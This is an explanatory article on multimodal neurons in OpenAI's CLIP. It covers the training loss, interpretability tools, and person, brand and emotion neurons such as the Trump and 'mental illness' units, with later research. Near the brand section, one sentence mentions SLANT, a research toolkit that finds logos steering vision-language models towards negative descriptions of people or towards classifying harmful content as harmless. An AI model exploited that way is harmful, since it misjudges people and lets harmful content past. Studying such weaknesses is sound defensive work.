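# Multimodal neurons in CLIP and their responses to text and images

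## CLIP, its neurons and the tools used to examine them

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a computer-vision model that OpenAI announced in January 2021. It learned to match pictures with captions. Its image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and its text encoder turns a sentence into a list of the same length, so that a program can compare the two. Like other neural networks, the image encoder consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron outputs a number, called its activation, that depends on the picture.

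Unit 244 in RN50x4, a mid-sized version of CLIP, responds strongly to photographs of Spider-Man in costume. It also responds to comic-book drawings of him, to spiders and spider-themed icons, and to a plain image of the word "spider". Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov found it while looking through the images that most activated each neuron. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes it and many similar neurons.

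Goh and colleagues use "multimodal neuron" to mean a neuron in the image encoder that responds to one subject in photographs, drawings and images of its name. The term comes from neuroscience, where researchers had found cells that behave similarly, called concept cells, in the human medial temporal lobe. Neurons in older vision networks responded to a narrower range of images. For example, Goh and colleagues show that a person detector in Inception v1, an earlier image classifier, responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

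"Text" can mean two things with CLIP. A caption goes into the text encoder as a string of characters. Pictured text, such as the word "spider" that activates unit 244, goes into the image encoder as pixels, and the text encoder is not involved. Goh and colleagues treat agreement between the two encoders as an expected result of training. They were more interested that the image encoder, on its own, groups a printed word with a man in a mask.

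### How CLIP learned to match images and captions

For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million pairs of images and text from the internet. To cover many subjects, they used 500,000 search queries, starting from every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query.

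The CLIP team first tried having the model predict the exact words of each caption. This model learned to recognise the classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, three times more slowly than one that predicted only which words the caption contained, regardless of order. The team then dropped word prediction and trained the model only to match captions to images, which improved efficiency by another factor of four.

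CLIP trains on batches of N image-caption pairs. The image encoder turns each image into a vector, called its embedding, and the text encoder does the same for each caption. The training program computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption, which is the dot product of their vectors divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, which gives more than a billion image-caption combinations per batch.

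A batch of three is enough to see the arithmetic. The similarities below are invented.

| | "Spider-Man at the comic fair" | "A garden spider in its web" | "Our pizza in Naples" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a man in costume | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Photo of a spider | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Photo of a pizza | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

The program first multiplies all the similarities by a scale factor (the inverse of the temperature) that the model learns during training. In CLIP this factor started at about 14 and could not exceed 100; this example uses 20. The spider photo then has scores of 4, 5 and 1 for the three captions. A softmax, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials, turns these into probabilities of 27%, 72% and 1%. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the right caption's probability, here −ln 0.72, or about 0.33. The right captions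 for the costume and pizza photos have probabilities of 94% and 98%, so their penalties are only 0.07 and 0.02. The mean over the three images is about 0.14.

The training program repeats the calculation down the columns, this time matching each caption to the images. The correct images get probabilities of 87%, 87% and 98%, and the mean penalty is about 0.10. The loss for the batch is the average of the row and column means, 0.12. Uniform guesses would give a loss of ln 3, about 1.10. The program then adjusts the weights of both encoders to lower the loss. In this batch, most of the correction applies to the spider photo, whose embedding moves towards that of its own caption and away from that of the Spider-Man caption.

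The training procedure doesn't specify which features the image encoder should develop. The contrastive loss may not be essential for multimodal neurons. Goh and colleagues looked at an earlier version of the model that had learned by predicting captions word by word, and thought its features were "pretty similar" to CLIP's. The comparison was informal, but it suggests that the captions matter more than the contrastive loss.

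### Zero-shot classification and the linear probe

Because CLIP can rank captions, it can also classify images. The user writes one sentence per class, such as "a photo of a pizza" and "a photo of a spider", and the text encoder turns each into an embedding. CLIP assigns the image to the class whose sentence has the most similar embedding. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no further training on labelled examples. One can also view the text encoder as producing a classifier's weights on demand, one set for each sentence.

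CLIP's accuracy depends on how the class names are worded. The word "boxer" could mean a dog or an athlete, so for a collection of pet photographs Radford and colleagues added "a type of pet" to each sentence. On ImageNet, the frame "a photo of a …" raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over the class name alone, and averaging the embeddings of 80 different frames added another 3.5. The best CLIP model of 2021 reached 76.2%, matching the original ResNet-50 without using any of the 1.28 million labelled ImageNet photographs that ResNet-50 was trained on.

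A linear probe measures what information is present in a model's activations. The experimenter freezes the model, records its activations for a set of labelled images, and trains a simple classifier that can only use weighted sums of those activations. With this method, CLIP reached 85.4% accuracy on ImageNet. Radford and colleagues also rendered sentences from a sentiment-analysis dataset as images and trained a probe on the image encoder's output. The probe reached 80.5% accuracy, about the same as a simple method that was given the sentences as text, so the encoder evidently does more with pictured text than detect letters.

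Goh and colleagues used a sparse probe, a classifier restricted to a few neurons. With an average of three neurons per ImageNet class, the correct class was among its top five predictions 56.4% of the time, which is poor for an ImageNet classifier but remarkable for one using so few neurons. A successful probe shows only that a classifier can extract the information. CLIP may not use it in the same way when comparing images with captions.

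### Where the neurons sit

Radford and colleagues trained eight versions of CLIP, which differ mainly in the image encoder. Five use a ResNet, a convolutional network in which each layer slides small filters across the output of the layer before it, starting with the image. Each filter produces a channel, a map of how strongly its pattern appears at each position. One of these five versions, RN50x4, uses roughly four times the computation of a ResNet-50, takes images of 288 by 288 pixels and has 2,560 channels in its last convolutional layer. Those channels are the neurons that Goh and colleagues studied in most detail, and unit 244 is one of them.

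*Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) describes the steps between these neurons and the output. Each activation passes through a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. An attention-pooling layer then condenses the activation map into a single vector. It averages the activations over all positions, uses this average to set the weight of each position, adds up the weighted positions, and projects the result into the space that images and captions share. Only this layer separates a neuron in the last convolutional block from the comparison with captions, so it is less surprising that such a neuron responds to a subject rather than a shape.

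The other three versions use a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and passes them through a stack of attention layers, where every patch can take in information from every other. Radford and colleagues found this design about three times as compute-efficient as the ResNets, and their best model was a vision transformer. A vision transformer has no final convolutional layer, so it has no unit in the same place as unit 244. Bu and Gandelsman point out that the output of a transformer-based CLIP can be written as a sum of contributions from its layers, whereas the ResNet applies a ReLU after every addition, which prevents this decomposition. Methods made for one design therefore often fail on the other, and a finding about neurons in RN50x4 needs to be retested before anyone applies it to a transformer.

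Goh and colleagues found multimodal neurons in all the ResNet versions they examined. They had trouble getting feature visualization, one of their main tools, to work on the largest models and could not say why.

### Tools for examining a neuron

The simplest tool is a set of dataset examples. Researchers run a large collection of images through the model and select those that activate a given neuron most. They found the Spider-Man neuron this way. The images are real, so there is little doubt that they activate the neuron. But they show only its strongest responses, and most of a neuron's activity is much weaker. Goh and colleagues mention a morning neuron that also fires, more weakly, for pictures of breakfast, which someone who looked only at the top images could easily miss.

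Feature visualization creates a synthetic image that activates a neuron as strongly as possible. The program calculates how a small change in each pixel would alter the neuron's activation, adjusts the pixels to raise it, and repeats this many times. A multimodal neuron is hard to visualize this way because several quite different kinds of image, called its facets, activate it. The optimisation tends either to mix two facets into an incoherent image or to show one and leave out the rest.

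To get around this, Goh and colleagues developed faceted feature visualization, which steers the optimisation towards a chosen theme such as faces, logos, buildings or text. They first train a linear probe on a lower layer of the network to tell images of the theme from ordinary ones. They then maximise

f(g(x)) + w · (g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

where x is the image, g(x) the activations at the lower layer, f the rest of the path up to the neuron, and w the weights of the probe. The first term is the neuron's activation. The second rewards lower-layer activity that fits the theme, but multiplies it, element by element (⊙), by how much that activity matters to the neuron (∇f). Without this filter the pictures came out far worse. The choice of themes remains with the researcher, however, and a facet that nobody thought to ask for may never appear.

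A more direct method for pictured text is to render a long list of English words as images, one word per image, and rank them by how strongly they activate the neuron. A high rank can reflect a word's spelling rather than its meaning. Goh and colleagues also found typographic neurons, such as a detector for the ending "-ing", whose response depends roughly on how many letters must change to turn one string into another. Because the list contains only isolated English words, it also does not show how the neuron responds to other languages or to a word on a shop sign in a street scene.

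The conditional-probability plot is the most careful of the tools. It covers a neuron's whole range of activations, including the negative values that the ReLU removes, which were often interpretable too. The researchers divide this range into equal steps and sample a fixed number of images for each step. Filling the outermost steps can require searching through millions of images. A person then sorts the images into categories without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron. The plot shows the share of images in each category at each level of activation. Nick Cammarata made these plots for the 2021 article and labelled more than 1,500 images for them. Blind labelling prevents the labeller from favouring the expected category for images with high activations, although the labeller still knows the hypothesis when choosing the categories.

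These plots measure precision, the share of strongly activating images that show the expected subject. They don't measure recall, the share of all pictures of the subject that make the neuron fire, because the great majority of images give activations close to zero. Suppose a million images include 1,000 of Spider-Man, and the neuron stays near zero for 900 of those. If about 900,000 other images also give activations near zero, a labeller who draws 20 images from that step has about a 2% chance of finding any of the 900. The plot would look excellent even though the neuron misses 90% of Spider-Man pictures. For one neuron, Goh and colleagues also searched the web for pictures of particular people and measured the response to each. That does address recall if the search results are typical, which is hard to check.

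These tools examine one neuron at a time, but not everything CLIP can recognise has its own neuron. For example, the model could often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, yet OpenAI's staff found no San Francisco neuron. The tools also record only what activates a neuron, so they don't show what the rest of the network does with the activation. OpenAI published the weights of RN50x4, along with dataset examples and visualizations for every neuron, so that others could investigate the model themselves.

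Most multimodal language models in 2026 still take in images through a pretrained encoder, according to *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), which uses SigLIP 2, a successor to CLIP, as its example. The SigLIP family replaces CLIP's softmax with a loss that treats each image-caption pair independently (*Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, 2026). Some recent models have no separate encoder, including Gemma 4 12B, one of the models examined in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (Ge, Li and Qiu, 2026).

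## Inspecting single neurons: people, brands and fictional characters

Goh and colleagues used these tools on the last convolutional layer of four CLIP models and sorted selected neurons into families. They labeled each neuron by hand after looking at hundreds of stimuli.

| Family | What its neurons respond to |
|---|---|
| Person | One public or historical figure |
| Fictional universe | Characters and ideas from one invented world |
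| Brand | One brand |
| Region | A part of the world, from a hemisphere down to a city |
| Emotion | Expressions, words and scenes that go with a feeling |
| Religion | Symbols, buildings, icons and texts of one religion |
| Person trait | Gender, age, or features such as a moustache |
| Art style | A way of drawing, rendering or photographing |
| Image feature | Ordinary objects, but also watermarks or bunny ears |
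| Holiday | Its name, decorations and customs |
| Time | A day, month, season, year or era |
| Colour | Objects of one colour |
| Counting | A certain number of copies of the same thing |
| Typographic | Spelling, such as the ending "-ing" |
| Abstract concept | Subjects that fit none of the other families |
| Polysemantic | Several subjects with no clear connection |

Multimodal neurons also respond to concepts other than famous names. A neuron for the colour yellow also fires for images of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". OpenAI lists some of the stranger units in RN50x4 by number. Units 17, 202 and 310 seem to count, units 75, 122 and 587 respond to art styles, and unit 1640 responds to signs of digital alteration.

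### People and fictional characters

The Spider-Man neuron responds to the character's costume, to spiders and to the printed word "spider". It also responds to Spider-Man's alter ego, Peter Parker, and to heroes and villains from half a century of Spider-Man comics and films. Goh and colleagues discuss it among the person neurons, though it would fit just as well under fictional universes. These families are groupings made to help readers, and the network has no marked boundaries between them.

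A Jesus Christ neuron responds to crosses, crowns of thorns, paintings of Jesus and his written name. Its feature visualization shows a baby in the arms of the Virgin Mary. A Hitler neuron responds to his face and body, Nazi symbols, historical documents and, more loosely, German food. Its visualization shows swastikas and a figure who seems to be giving a Nazi salute.

The food on that list is odd because few people would caption a plate of sausages with Hitler's name. The neuron presumably responds to something about Germany as well. A label like "Hitler neuron" summarises the strongest responses, but weaker ones can be to a related subject.

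Neurons for fictional universes are broader than neurons for a single person or character. Goh and colleagues found one for *Star Wars* and one for the television series *Friends*. The *Friends* neuron fires for Jennifer Aniston, one of the show's stars, although they found no neuron for Aniston herself.

### The Donald Trump neuron

The person neuron that Goh and colleagues studied most closely responds to Donald Trump. It fires for photographs of him in many settings, for effigies and caricatures of him, and for his slogans and symbols, such as "The Wall" and "Make America Great Again" hats. It fires more weakly for people who worked closely with him, including Mike Pence, his first vice-president, and Steve Bannon, his former adviser.

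The team labelled about 650 images for this neuron's conditional-probability plot. More than 90% of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump.

Activations have no natural scale, so the plot measures them in multiples of the neuron's standard deviation, counted from zero. If activations followed a bell curve, a value of 30 would practically never occur. Their distribution has much thicker tails, but such values must still be rare. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/k² of the values in any distribution can lie k or more standard deviations from the mean. For k = 30, that is one in 900. If the mean is close to zero, the 90% figure therefore describes at most about 0.1% of all images. The responses to Pence and Bannon are among the weaker activations, which are far more common.

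The images with the lowest activations are harder to group. They showed musicians such as Nicki Minaj and Eminem, the video game Fortnite, civil rights activists such as Martin Luther King Jr., and rainbow flags. While labelling, the researchers noticed that images related to black and gay rights consistently gave strongly negative values. There were only four such images, so they ran a small follow-up. They searched Google Images for "black rights" and "gay rights" and took the top ten results for each without looking at the activations first. These images reliably fell between about 3 and 6 standard deviations below zero. The effect was weaker for broad symbols, such as a picture of several black teenagers raising their fists, which gave −2.5. Rainbow flags and photographs of King always gave −4 or lower.

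Collecting the images before measuring them makes it unlikely that the result from the first four was a fluke. But the test had no comparison group, such as ten pictures for "animal rights" or "workers' rights", to show whether the neuron responds to these two movements or to campaign imagery in general. Minaj and Fortnite also fit poorly with a purely political interpretation.

The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so a rainbow flag at −4 has the same effect on the rest of the network, through this neuron, as any picture that leaves it at zero. The negative values are evidence of something about how training shaped the neuron's inputs, but they don't show that CLIP counts a rainbow flag as evidence against Trump. CLIP could still do so through other neurons.

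#### A landscape of associations

The team sampled the 650 images by activation level. In another experiment, they searched for "X giving a speech at a microphone", with eleven names in place of X, and removed every photograph that didn't show the person's face clearly. They then took the median activation for each person. Using the same phrase keeps the setting roughly constant, which makes the comparison between people fairer.

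The plot runs from Nelson Mandela and King at one end, through Jeff Bezos, Steve Jobs, Hitler, Barack Obama, Ted Cruz, Hillary Clinton, Bannon and Pence, to Trump at the other. Cruz and Clinton both ran against Trump in 2016. Their place next to his allies suggests that the neuron's response depends on how often people are mentioned together, regardless of their opinions of each other.

Goh and colleagues suggest thinking of a person neuron as a landscape of associations, "with the person themself as simply the tallest peak". The Trump neuron activates most strongly for Trump, less strongly for Pence and Bannon, and much less for King. The ReLU then sets any negative activations to zero. Someone who looks only at the top images sees Trump and calls the neuron a Trump detector, but later layers receive all of its positive activations, including the weaker ones.

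"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" compares the neurons to topic features in word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. On that view, the Trump neuron represents something like "Trump and what is often discussed with him". An Obama neuron that also fires for Michelle Obama fits this pattern.

The experiment doesn't show whether the neuron responds to Pence himself or to his surroundings. A photograph of Pence at a microphone may contain a campaign banner, a slogan or a flag, and any of these could activate the neuron. Selecting photographs with clear faces doesn't remove the background. Testing cropped faces, or photographs of Pence from before he joined Trump's campaign, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

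### Which people get a neuron

Trump was the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found a neuron in every CLIP model they examined; the other people with their own neurons varied between models. They describe who gets a neuron as partly random, but apparently related to how common a person is in the training data and how intensely people react to them. The data dates from 2019, and they suggest that if OpenAI had collected it in 2016, there would probably have been a Hillary Clinton neuron too. Instead, they found a few neurons that responded weakly to her but more strongly to something else.

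This impression is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. People who provoke strong reactions also tend to appear in many pictures, so a few famous names aren't enough to separate the two causes. Separating them would require counting how often each name occurs in the captions, then finding people who appear often but provoke little reaction, or who are divisive but rarely appear. The role of chance is just as hard to judge, because the models differ in size. Training the same design several times from different random starting points would be a better way to test it.

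Most of the people CLIP can recognise have no neuron of their own, and the model represents them with combinations of neurons, often ones for related subjects. For example, Goh and colleagues note that the Trump neuron fires for Mike Pence and so helps represent him. Whether someone has a neuron is therefore a poor measure of whether CLIP can name them. A search for person neurons can also miss some, so failing to find one doesn't show that none exists.

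Goh and colleagues point to CLIP's training captions to explain why a vision model would have such neurons. A caption for a photograph taken in a stadium is hard to match to its image without knowing the sport, and perhaps the players. A caption for a photograph of a politician at a lectern is hard to match without recognizing the politician, because the scene contains few other clues. Strong feelings about a public figure may also shape the caption, whatever else is in the picture. To match images with such captions, the image encoder needs features for cultural knowledge as well as for objects and scenes.

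"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" argues that CLIP's text encoder is likely to learn features for topics, as language models generally do. For the text and image encoders to agree, either the text encoder has to drop these features or the image encoder has to develop visual counterparts. This would also explain why the earlier model that learned to write captions had similar features, since it also needed cultural knowledge.

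Goh and colleagues presumed that face-recognition models also contain person neurons, and *Deeply learned face representations are sparse, selective, and robust* (2014) had already described something similar in the face-recognition network DeepID2+. For a given person, some neurons were strongly active, a middle group hardly distinguished that person from others, and the lowest-ranked group seldom fired. The network had to tell individuals apart, and it developed neurons that helped it do so. These neurons responded only to faces, while the person neurons in CLIP also respond to names and symbols.

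*Deep Sparse Coding for Invariant Multimodal Halle Berry Neurons* (2017) describes a model with a joint layer for pictures and text, trained to favour activity in only a few neurons at a time. Neuron 326 responded strongly to both Halle Berry's face and the text of her name. In a test with 75 image-text pairs of her and 75 random inputs, nearly all of the Berry inputs activated it more than the random ones did. Other neurons responded to George Bush, Colin Powell and Gerhard Schroeder. In a conventional autoencoder used for comparison, the three most active neurons were not multimodal. Neurons that respond to both a person's face and name therefore predate CLIP, but the researchers built this model with a layer to join pictures and text, whereas CLIP's image encoder receives only pixels.

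### Brand neurons

Brand neurons respond to brands much as person neurons respond to people. CLIP has one for Nike, for example. A swoosh on a white background, a running shoe and the word "Nike" on a box look very different, but their captions probably all include the brand's name. Training moves the embeddings of all three images towards those of captions containing that name, and a neuron that fires for all three is an efficient way to do this.

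CLIP could also use separate neurons for the logo, the shoe and the word, and the attention-pooling layer could add up their contributions to reach a similar embedding. One therefore has to check whether a single neuron responds to all three.

It is hard to check whether a neuron responds to a brand itself, because many logos contain the brand's name and the neuron may only be responding to the letters. The clearest test uses three sets of images: the symbol without words, the product without markings, and the name in plain type.

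In *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024) re-examined individual neurons in CLIP with much less manual work. They studied 512 of the 2,048 neurons in the last layer before attention pooling in the ResNet-50 version. For each neuron, they took the 100 images that activated it most, out of a million from the web, and kept 36 that resembled one another. They then asked GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that accepts images, to name what the 36 had in common.

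Neuron 11 was labeled "nfl team merchandise", where NFL stands for American football's National Football League. Hoang and colleagues tested each label against related concepts suggested by a language model, such as tennis team merchandise. An image generator made 50 pictures of the labeled concept and 50 of the alternatives. The score is the share of all 2,500 possible pairs in which the picture of the labeled concept activates the neuron more. Chance would give about half, but neuron 11 scored 0.984, or 2,460 pairs, so it evidently doesn't just respond to any sportswear with a logo.

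The procedure also gave more specific labels to neurons that respond to writing. MILAN, an older labelling program, had described 168 of the 512 neurons only as "text". GPT-4V could often name the particular word or the kind of source the text came from, such as video games.

However, selecting similar images is a problem for multimodal neurons. If a neuron responds to 70 shoes and 30 printed words, a search for 36 images that look alike may well return only shoes. The near-miss test would then confirm a label that covers the shoes but not the words. Hoang and colleagues show that neuron 11 distinguishes football merchandise from its neighbours, but they don't show that it responds to the letters "NFL" on their own.

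Results from vision transformers raise the question of whether such joint units exist everywhere. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, trained a sparse network on the output of each attention head, one of the parallel parts of an attention layer. The resulting units responded either to objects, such as Siamese cats, or to pictures that had only similar printed text in common. One of the text units grouped "Tamron" with "Tabor". Tamron makes camera lenses, so a neuron for the brand should also respond to pictures of lenses, but this unit seems to follow the spelling.

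Liu and colleagues' results do not rule out brand units in transformers. They examined the heads separately, before the network combines their outputs, and a later unit could still respond to both a brand's logo and its name. One of their two measures can also give multimodal units low scores. It is the average similarity, in CLIP's embedding space, between the images that activate a unit, and they treat a low value as a sign that the unit responds to text. If a unit responds to five shoes and five printed words, with a similarity of 0.8 within each group and 0.4 between them, its average is about 0.58, compared with 0.8 for a unit that responds only to shoes. The score would therefore place a brand unit closer to the units that respond to text. Their other measure, which tracks how much a unit depends on the parts of the image that contain text, helps somewhat, but they average both measures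 over all the units in a head.

Later models built on image encoders also link logos to names in their answers. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Map Logos to Text via Semantic Entanglement*, showed wordless logos to four models that answer questions about images. The models wrongly reported text in 53% (OpenAI o3) to 66% (LLaVA-1.6) of cases. When shown the McDonald's arches without letters, they answered "McDonald's" and often stated that the word was visible. Instructing them to extract only text they could read did not solve the problem.

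In LLaVA-1.6, Li and colleagues traced part of the effect to the projector, which converts the image encoder's output into input for the language model. They trained a linear probe to predict these errors, then set the 32 most predictive dimensions to zero. The error rate on wordless logos fell by 29.6 percentage points, while accuracy on logos made of text fell by 3.2 points. Removing 32 random dimensions had almost no effect.

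This confusion would be expected if an image encoder used the same unit for a logo and a name, because the language model couldn't distinguish the two from that unit alone. But it could also arise in the projector or the language model, and Li and colleagues did not examine single neurons in the encoder. They also describe wider associations, such as luxury for Louis Vuitton and athleticism for Nike, which somewhat resemble the Trump neuron's weaker responses to related subjects. *SLANT* (2024) describes a toolkit for finding logos whose associations push vision-language models towards negative descriptions of people or lead them to classify harmful content as harmless.

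### From what activates a neuron to what it does

Inspection can establish that a neuron responds more strongly to Trump than to Pence, and that it responds similarly to caricatures and photographs of Trump, but not what CLIP uses the neuron for. For example, the Trump neuron also fires for Pence, but that doesn't establish the claim that it helps to represent him. Whether it helps CLIP match his photograph with the caption "Mike Pence" depends on what the later layers do with the activation. One could test this by setting the neuron to zero and seeing whether the match gets worse.

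Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, developed a faster version of this test for transformer-based CLIPs. They first trained a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the final image representation as a combination of a few active components out of 30,000. They then estimated how much component j contributes to the similarity y between an image and a caption:

R_j = y − y(with a_j set to 0) ≈ a_j · ∂y/∂a_j

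Here a_j is the component's activation, and the derivative measures how much y changes when a_j rises slightly. For example, if the activation is 4 and the derivative is 0.01, the contribution is 0.04. If the derivative is zero for another caption, the same activation contributes nothing. A component can also matter less than its own match with the caption suggests, because strengthening a matching component adds little when the image already fits the caption well.

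The formula is an approximation, so Dreyer and colleagues checked it on 5,000 ImageNet pictures. When they removed components in order of estimated contribution, the similarity to the class name fell faster than with the other rankings they tried. They also found more than 220 cases in which components contributed unexpectedly strongly to the wrong class. Some involved words with two meanings, such as "crane". Inspecting a component that responds only to construction cranes would reveal no problem, but the component could still raise the score of a caption meant for the bird.

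## Emotion neurons and how CLIP combines them

Goh and colleagues found dozens of neurons in CLIP that respond to emotions. They suggest that the model needs these neurons because a slight change in someone's expression can change the meaning of a picture, and so its caption.

A happiness neuron fires for smiles and for images of words such as "joy". A surprise neuron fires even when most of the face is hidden, and responds to slang such as "OMG!" and "WTF". Other emotion neurons respond to body language, drawings and the expressions of animals. Faceted feature visualization, when steered towards faces, produces pictures of smiles, crying and wide-eyed shock for this family of neurons.

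Some of these neurons are narrower, and others respond even without a face. A silly-expression neuron responds most to peace signs and to the duckface, a pout popular in selfies. A creative neuron responds to art studios. Goh and colleagues counted creativity as an emotion partly because it appears on some emotion wheels, which are charts for naming feelings. Other neurons respond mainly to something else but also help represent an emotion. For example, a neuron for jails contributes to "persecuted", and one for question marks contributes to "curious".

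### The "mental illness" neuron

One neuron in this family, which Goh and colleagues call the "mental illness" neuron, responds to a broad category of mental states. It fires when a picture contains words for bad mental states ("depression", "anxiety", "lonely"), words for treatment ("therapy", "psychology") or insults ("insane", "psycho"). It fires more weakly for drugs, sad or stressed faces and the names of negative emotions. Its activation is most negative for exercise, sports and music events, and is often below zero for photographs of pets and holidays.

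In the neuron's conditional-probability plot, the strongest activations all belong to unpleasant mental states. But strong activations are rare, and in the low to middle range the neuron represents common feelings such as sadness. A program that treated any activation as a sign of illness would therefore mostly flag people who look unhappy. It would probably also respond more strongly to a poster with the word "therapy" than to a photograph of someone crying.

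### From a caption to a weight for each neuron

English has far more words for emotions than CLIP has emotion neurons, yet the model can match pictures with many of the rarer words. To find out how, Goh and colleagues worked backwards from a caption to the neurons that raise its score. They used this approximation:

logit = x_imgᵀ W x_text / (|x_img| |x_text|)

The logit is the score of an image-caption pair before the softmax. The vector x_img contains the activations of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, x_text is the caption's embedding, and the bars denote a vector's length. W is a fixed matrix that connects x_img and x_text.

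The real calculation is more complicated, because of the attention-pooling layer, which computes

y = W_o W_v (Σ A_i x_i)

where x_i holds the activations at position i, A_i is the weight of that position, and W_o and W_v are fixed matrices. The weights A_i add up to 1, but they depend on the image, so y is not in general a fixed matrix times the activations. If the activations are the same at every position, however, the weights no longer matter, because any weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector. The approximation then works, apart from a constant. A photograph of a face against a blue sky is clearly not like this, and Goh and colleagues themselves call the approximation "somewhat extreme".

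Bu and Gandelsman later measured part of the error. The pooling layer has several attention heads, each with its own position weights, so one neuron can push the embedding in different directions depending on the image. When they replaced each neuron's contribution with its best single direction in RN50x16, a larger CLIP model, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 70.7% to 66.9%. When they gave every pair of neuron and head its own direction, accuracy didn't fall.

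A loss of about four points suggests that one direction per neuron is a usable simplification, at least for ImageNet classes. But Bu and Gandelsman took the size of each contribution from the real image, so they didn't test whether that size is proportional to the neuron's average activation, which the formula also assumes.

Once the caption is fixed, W x_text is a list with one weight per neuron. The table below gives an example with three neurons. The numbers are invented, and the weights already include the division by |x_text|.

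| | Success | Grumpy | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for "I feel jealous" | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| Weight for "I feel bored" | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Activations: scowling runner-up beside a trophy | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Activations: scowling teenager on a sofa | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Activations: smiling winner with a medal | 5 | 0 | 0 |

For the photo of the runner-up and the text "I feel jealous", the weighted sum is 0.5 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 − 0.3 × 0 = 3.9. The length of the activation vector is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the logit is 3.9 / 5 = 0.78. The same photo gets 0.20 for "I feel bored". The photo of the teenager gets 0.12 for "jealous" and 0.72 for "bored".

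The winner scores 0.50 for "jealous" and −0.20 for "bored", so with only these two captions, the program would choose "jealous" for a happy champion. "I feel proud" would presumably score higher. Doubling the winner's success activation would not change the 0.50, because the length of the vector doubles too. The division by length therefore favours images that activate both neurons over images that activate only one, however strongly.

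Goh and colleagues also used the formula in reverse. They fixed a neuron and changed a text step by step to find the wording that gave the neuron the highest logit. The results are half nonsense but easy to recognise. One for the happy neuron begins "love a smile like this", one for the crying neuron contains "sudden collapse crying", and one for the shocked neuron begins with "omg!". The researchers picked these examples from a set of 28, so they don't show how often the search gives a sensible result.

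### The published combinations

For the emotion words, Goh and colleagues used a list from Willcox's "feeling wheel" of 1982. They put each word into three captions, including "i am feeling …" and "a photo of me with a … expression on my face", and computed W x_text for each. They then trained a sparse classifier to tell the words apart by these weights, using few neurons. Some of the combinations they found are:

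| Emotion word | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Jealous | success + grumpy |
| Bored | relaxed + grumpy |
| Surprised | celebration + shock |
| Intimate | soft smile + heart − sick |
| Interested | question mark + heart |
| Inquisitive | question mark + shocked |

The mental illness neuron contributes to "stressed", "anxious" and "mad". Neurons for objects can also contribute, such as lightning to "powerful" and destruction to "let down". The combination for "embarrassed" includes a neuron for the years 2000 to 2012. Other combinations use neurons for ethnicity, body weight or sexual orientation.

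These combinations distinguish the emotion words on the list from one another, but they don't define the emotions. A neuron that contributes equally to all the words, perhaps one for faces, would not appear in them. Success and grumpiness distinguish "jealous" from the other words on this list, and a different list might have produced a different combination.

Goh and colleagues also acknowledged that the combination for "intimate" is reductive. Because sickness has a negative weight, a picture of someone sitting with a sick relative scores lower for intimacy.

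The researchers also manually removed neurons that respond to bigrams (pairs of adjacent letters or words) from the results. This makes the combinations easier to read, but those neurons may be important to how CLIP works. CLIP should match an image of the printed word "jealous" with the caption "I feel jealous", and neurons that respond to spelling are one way to do that.

Because the formula is only approximate, Goh and colleagues checked the combinations they published. For each one, they raised the activation of the neuron with the most weight while the model processed a blank image, and confirmed that the logit of the emotion word rose.

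I expect most readers will find this check more convincing than the weights alone, since it changes the model's activations directly. But it is still an easy test to pass, because a blank image has similar activations almost everywhere, which is where the approximation works best. The check also raises only one neuron in each combination, and it doesn't show that CLIP would score "jealous" above "angry" for a real photograph. A harder test would be to set both the success and the grumpy neuron to zero for photographs that CLIP labels "jealous", and see whether it then picks another word.

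### The emotion atlas and later work on encoders

Goh and colleagues also made an atlas of all the emotion words. They used non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates each word's list of weights as a sum of a few shared patterns, without subtracting any. With two patterns, the atlas roughly reproduced valence (how pleasant a feeling is) and arousal (how excited or calm it is), two axes psychologists often use to arrange emotions. With seven, it nearly reproduced a well-known set of categories: happy, surprised, sad, bad, disgusted, fearful and angry. It differed only in replacing "disgusted" with a group that included "valued", "loving", "lonely" and "insignificant".

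The atlas is calculated without any images. W is the same for every word, so words with similar text embeddings get similar weights. Much of the layout could therefore come from the text encoder rather than from how CLIP processes emotions in images.

Newer work provides some support for this. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Barycentric Guidance*, put emotion words into the caption "a portrait photo of a … face" and plotted the text embeddings along the two directions in which they varied most. The plots largely reproduced valence and arousal for two transformer-based CLIP models, sometimes after a rotation or reflection. Other captions and the emotion words alone gave similar plots. The method mostly failed for the encoders T5 and Qwen2.5-VL, which often placed opposite emotions side by side. Those encoders may still represent valence in directions other than the two plotted.

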